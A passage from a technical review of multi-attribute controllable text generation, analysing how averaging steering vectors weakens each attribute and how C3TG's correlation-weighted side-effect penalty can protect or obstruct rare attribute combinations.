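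Averaging unit vectors kept the text coherent by weakening every trait. If the $n$ vectors are perpendicular, the average gives each attribute only $1/n$ of the push it would get alone. When the total push has a fixed length, as in PPLM, rescaling the average to that length raises each attribute's share to only $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each of four attributes would get half the push it would get alone.

With four vectors, most methods had no positive effect on the requested traits in emails and summaries. Part of that failure comes from the change of task. Subbiah and colleagues had built the vectors from answers to short questions, and many single vectors also had weaker effects in emails and summaries. The four preferences in each set were meant to go together, so attributes that rarely occur together would probably be even harder to control jointly. Both models are small, and larger ones might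 tolerate stronger total steering.

### When a penalty for side effects blocks a rare combination

A system can prompt a model to rewrite a text, measure the side effects and prompt it again, instead of editing hidden states. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 2 7B and 17 classifier scores for emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity. The system first writes a draft by combining the next-token probabilities of several fine-tuned models. A second copy of Llama 2 then turns the classifier scores into instructions such as "slightly raise humor", and the system rewrites the draft in three stages, each focused on a few attributes.

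The system tries to minimize an energy:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\lvert C_i(x) - T_i \rvert + \sum_j \beta_j\,\lvert C_j(x) - C_j(x_{\text{prev}}) \rvert$$

$C_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for attribute $i$ in text $x$, $T_i$ is the target and $\alpha_i$ is the importance the user gives it. The second sum covers the attributes outside the current stage's focus and penalizes any change from the previous draft. If the focus is attribute $i$, the penalty weight for attribute $j$ is

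$$\beta_j = 0.3 \times \frac{\lvert \rho_{ij} \rvert}{\max_u \lvert \rho_{iu} \rvert}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores across a large set of texts. The attribute most strongly correlated with the focus gets a weight of 0.3, and an uncorrelated one gets zero.

The penalty often protects a rare combination. When making a gloomy business article cheerful, it would hold the business score steady while the sentiment changes, and would do so more firmly if topic and sentiment were more correlated. Li and colleagues tested an unusual pair, fear at 0.7 with joy at 1.0. The average distance from the targets was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for plain prompting, and other attributes drifted by 0.16 instead of 0.25.

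The penalty gets in the way when a correlated attribute also has to change. Suppose a gloomy match report should become cheerful business news, and the first stage concentrates on topic. Each unit of movement towards the sentiment target lowers the first sum by $\alpha_j$ and raises the second by $\beta_j$. The energy therefore discourages the change whenever

$$\beta_j > \alpha_j$$

With two equally important attributes, $\alpha_j$ is 0.5 and the condition can't hold, since $\beta_j$ is at most 0.3. But one example in *C3TG* uses weights of 0.5 for love, 0.3 for courage and 0.2 for formality. While the system concentrates on love, the penalty works against the requested change in formality if formality's correlation with love is more than two-thirds of the strongest correlation.

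An attribute with no target has an $\alpha$ of zero, so the energy penalizes every change to it. If a user asks only for more joy, the energy penalizes the resulting drop in sadness, though it would be unreasonable to call that drop a side effect. The penalty usually obstructs a change only temporarily, because it compares each draft with the previous one rather than the original. Once a draft containing the change is accepted, the next round no longer penalizes that change. An attribute is also exempt from the penalty when it becomes the focus. Penalizing only movement *away* from a target would avoid the conflict between two requested changes from the start.

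The correlations can reflect classifier errors. If the topic classifier gives cheerful business articles low business scores, the system will mistake cheerfulness for a drift off topic and try to undo it. Correlations are also symmetric, so they can't represent one-way effects like the one Braun and colleagues found, where steering toxicity affected sentiment but steering sentiment did not affect toxicity.

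Without the penalty, C3TG's attribute accuracy on short stories fell from 90.4% to 78.5%, so the penalty does more good than harm on ordinary requests. But plain prompting scored 89.5%, and human raters scored the two methods almost equally on how well the texts matched their attributes (4.74 out of 5 for C3TG and 4.73 for prompting). They rated C3TG's stories as more fluent, at 4.53 compared with 3.97.
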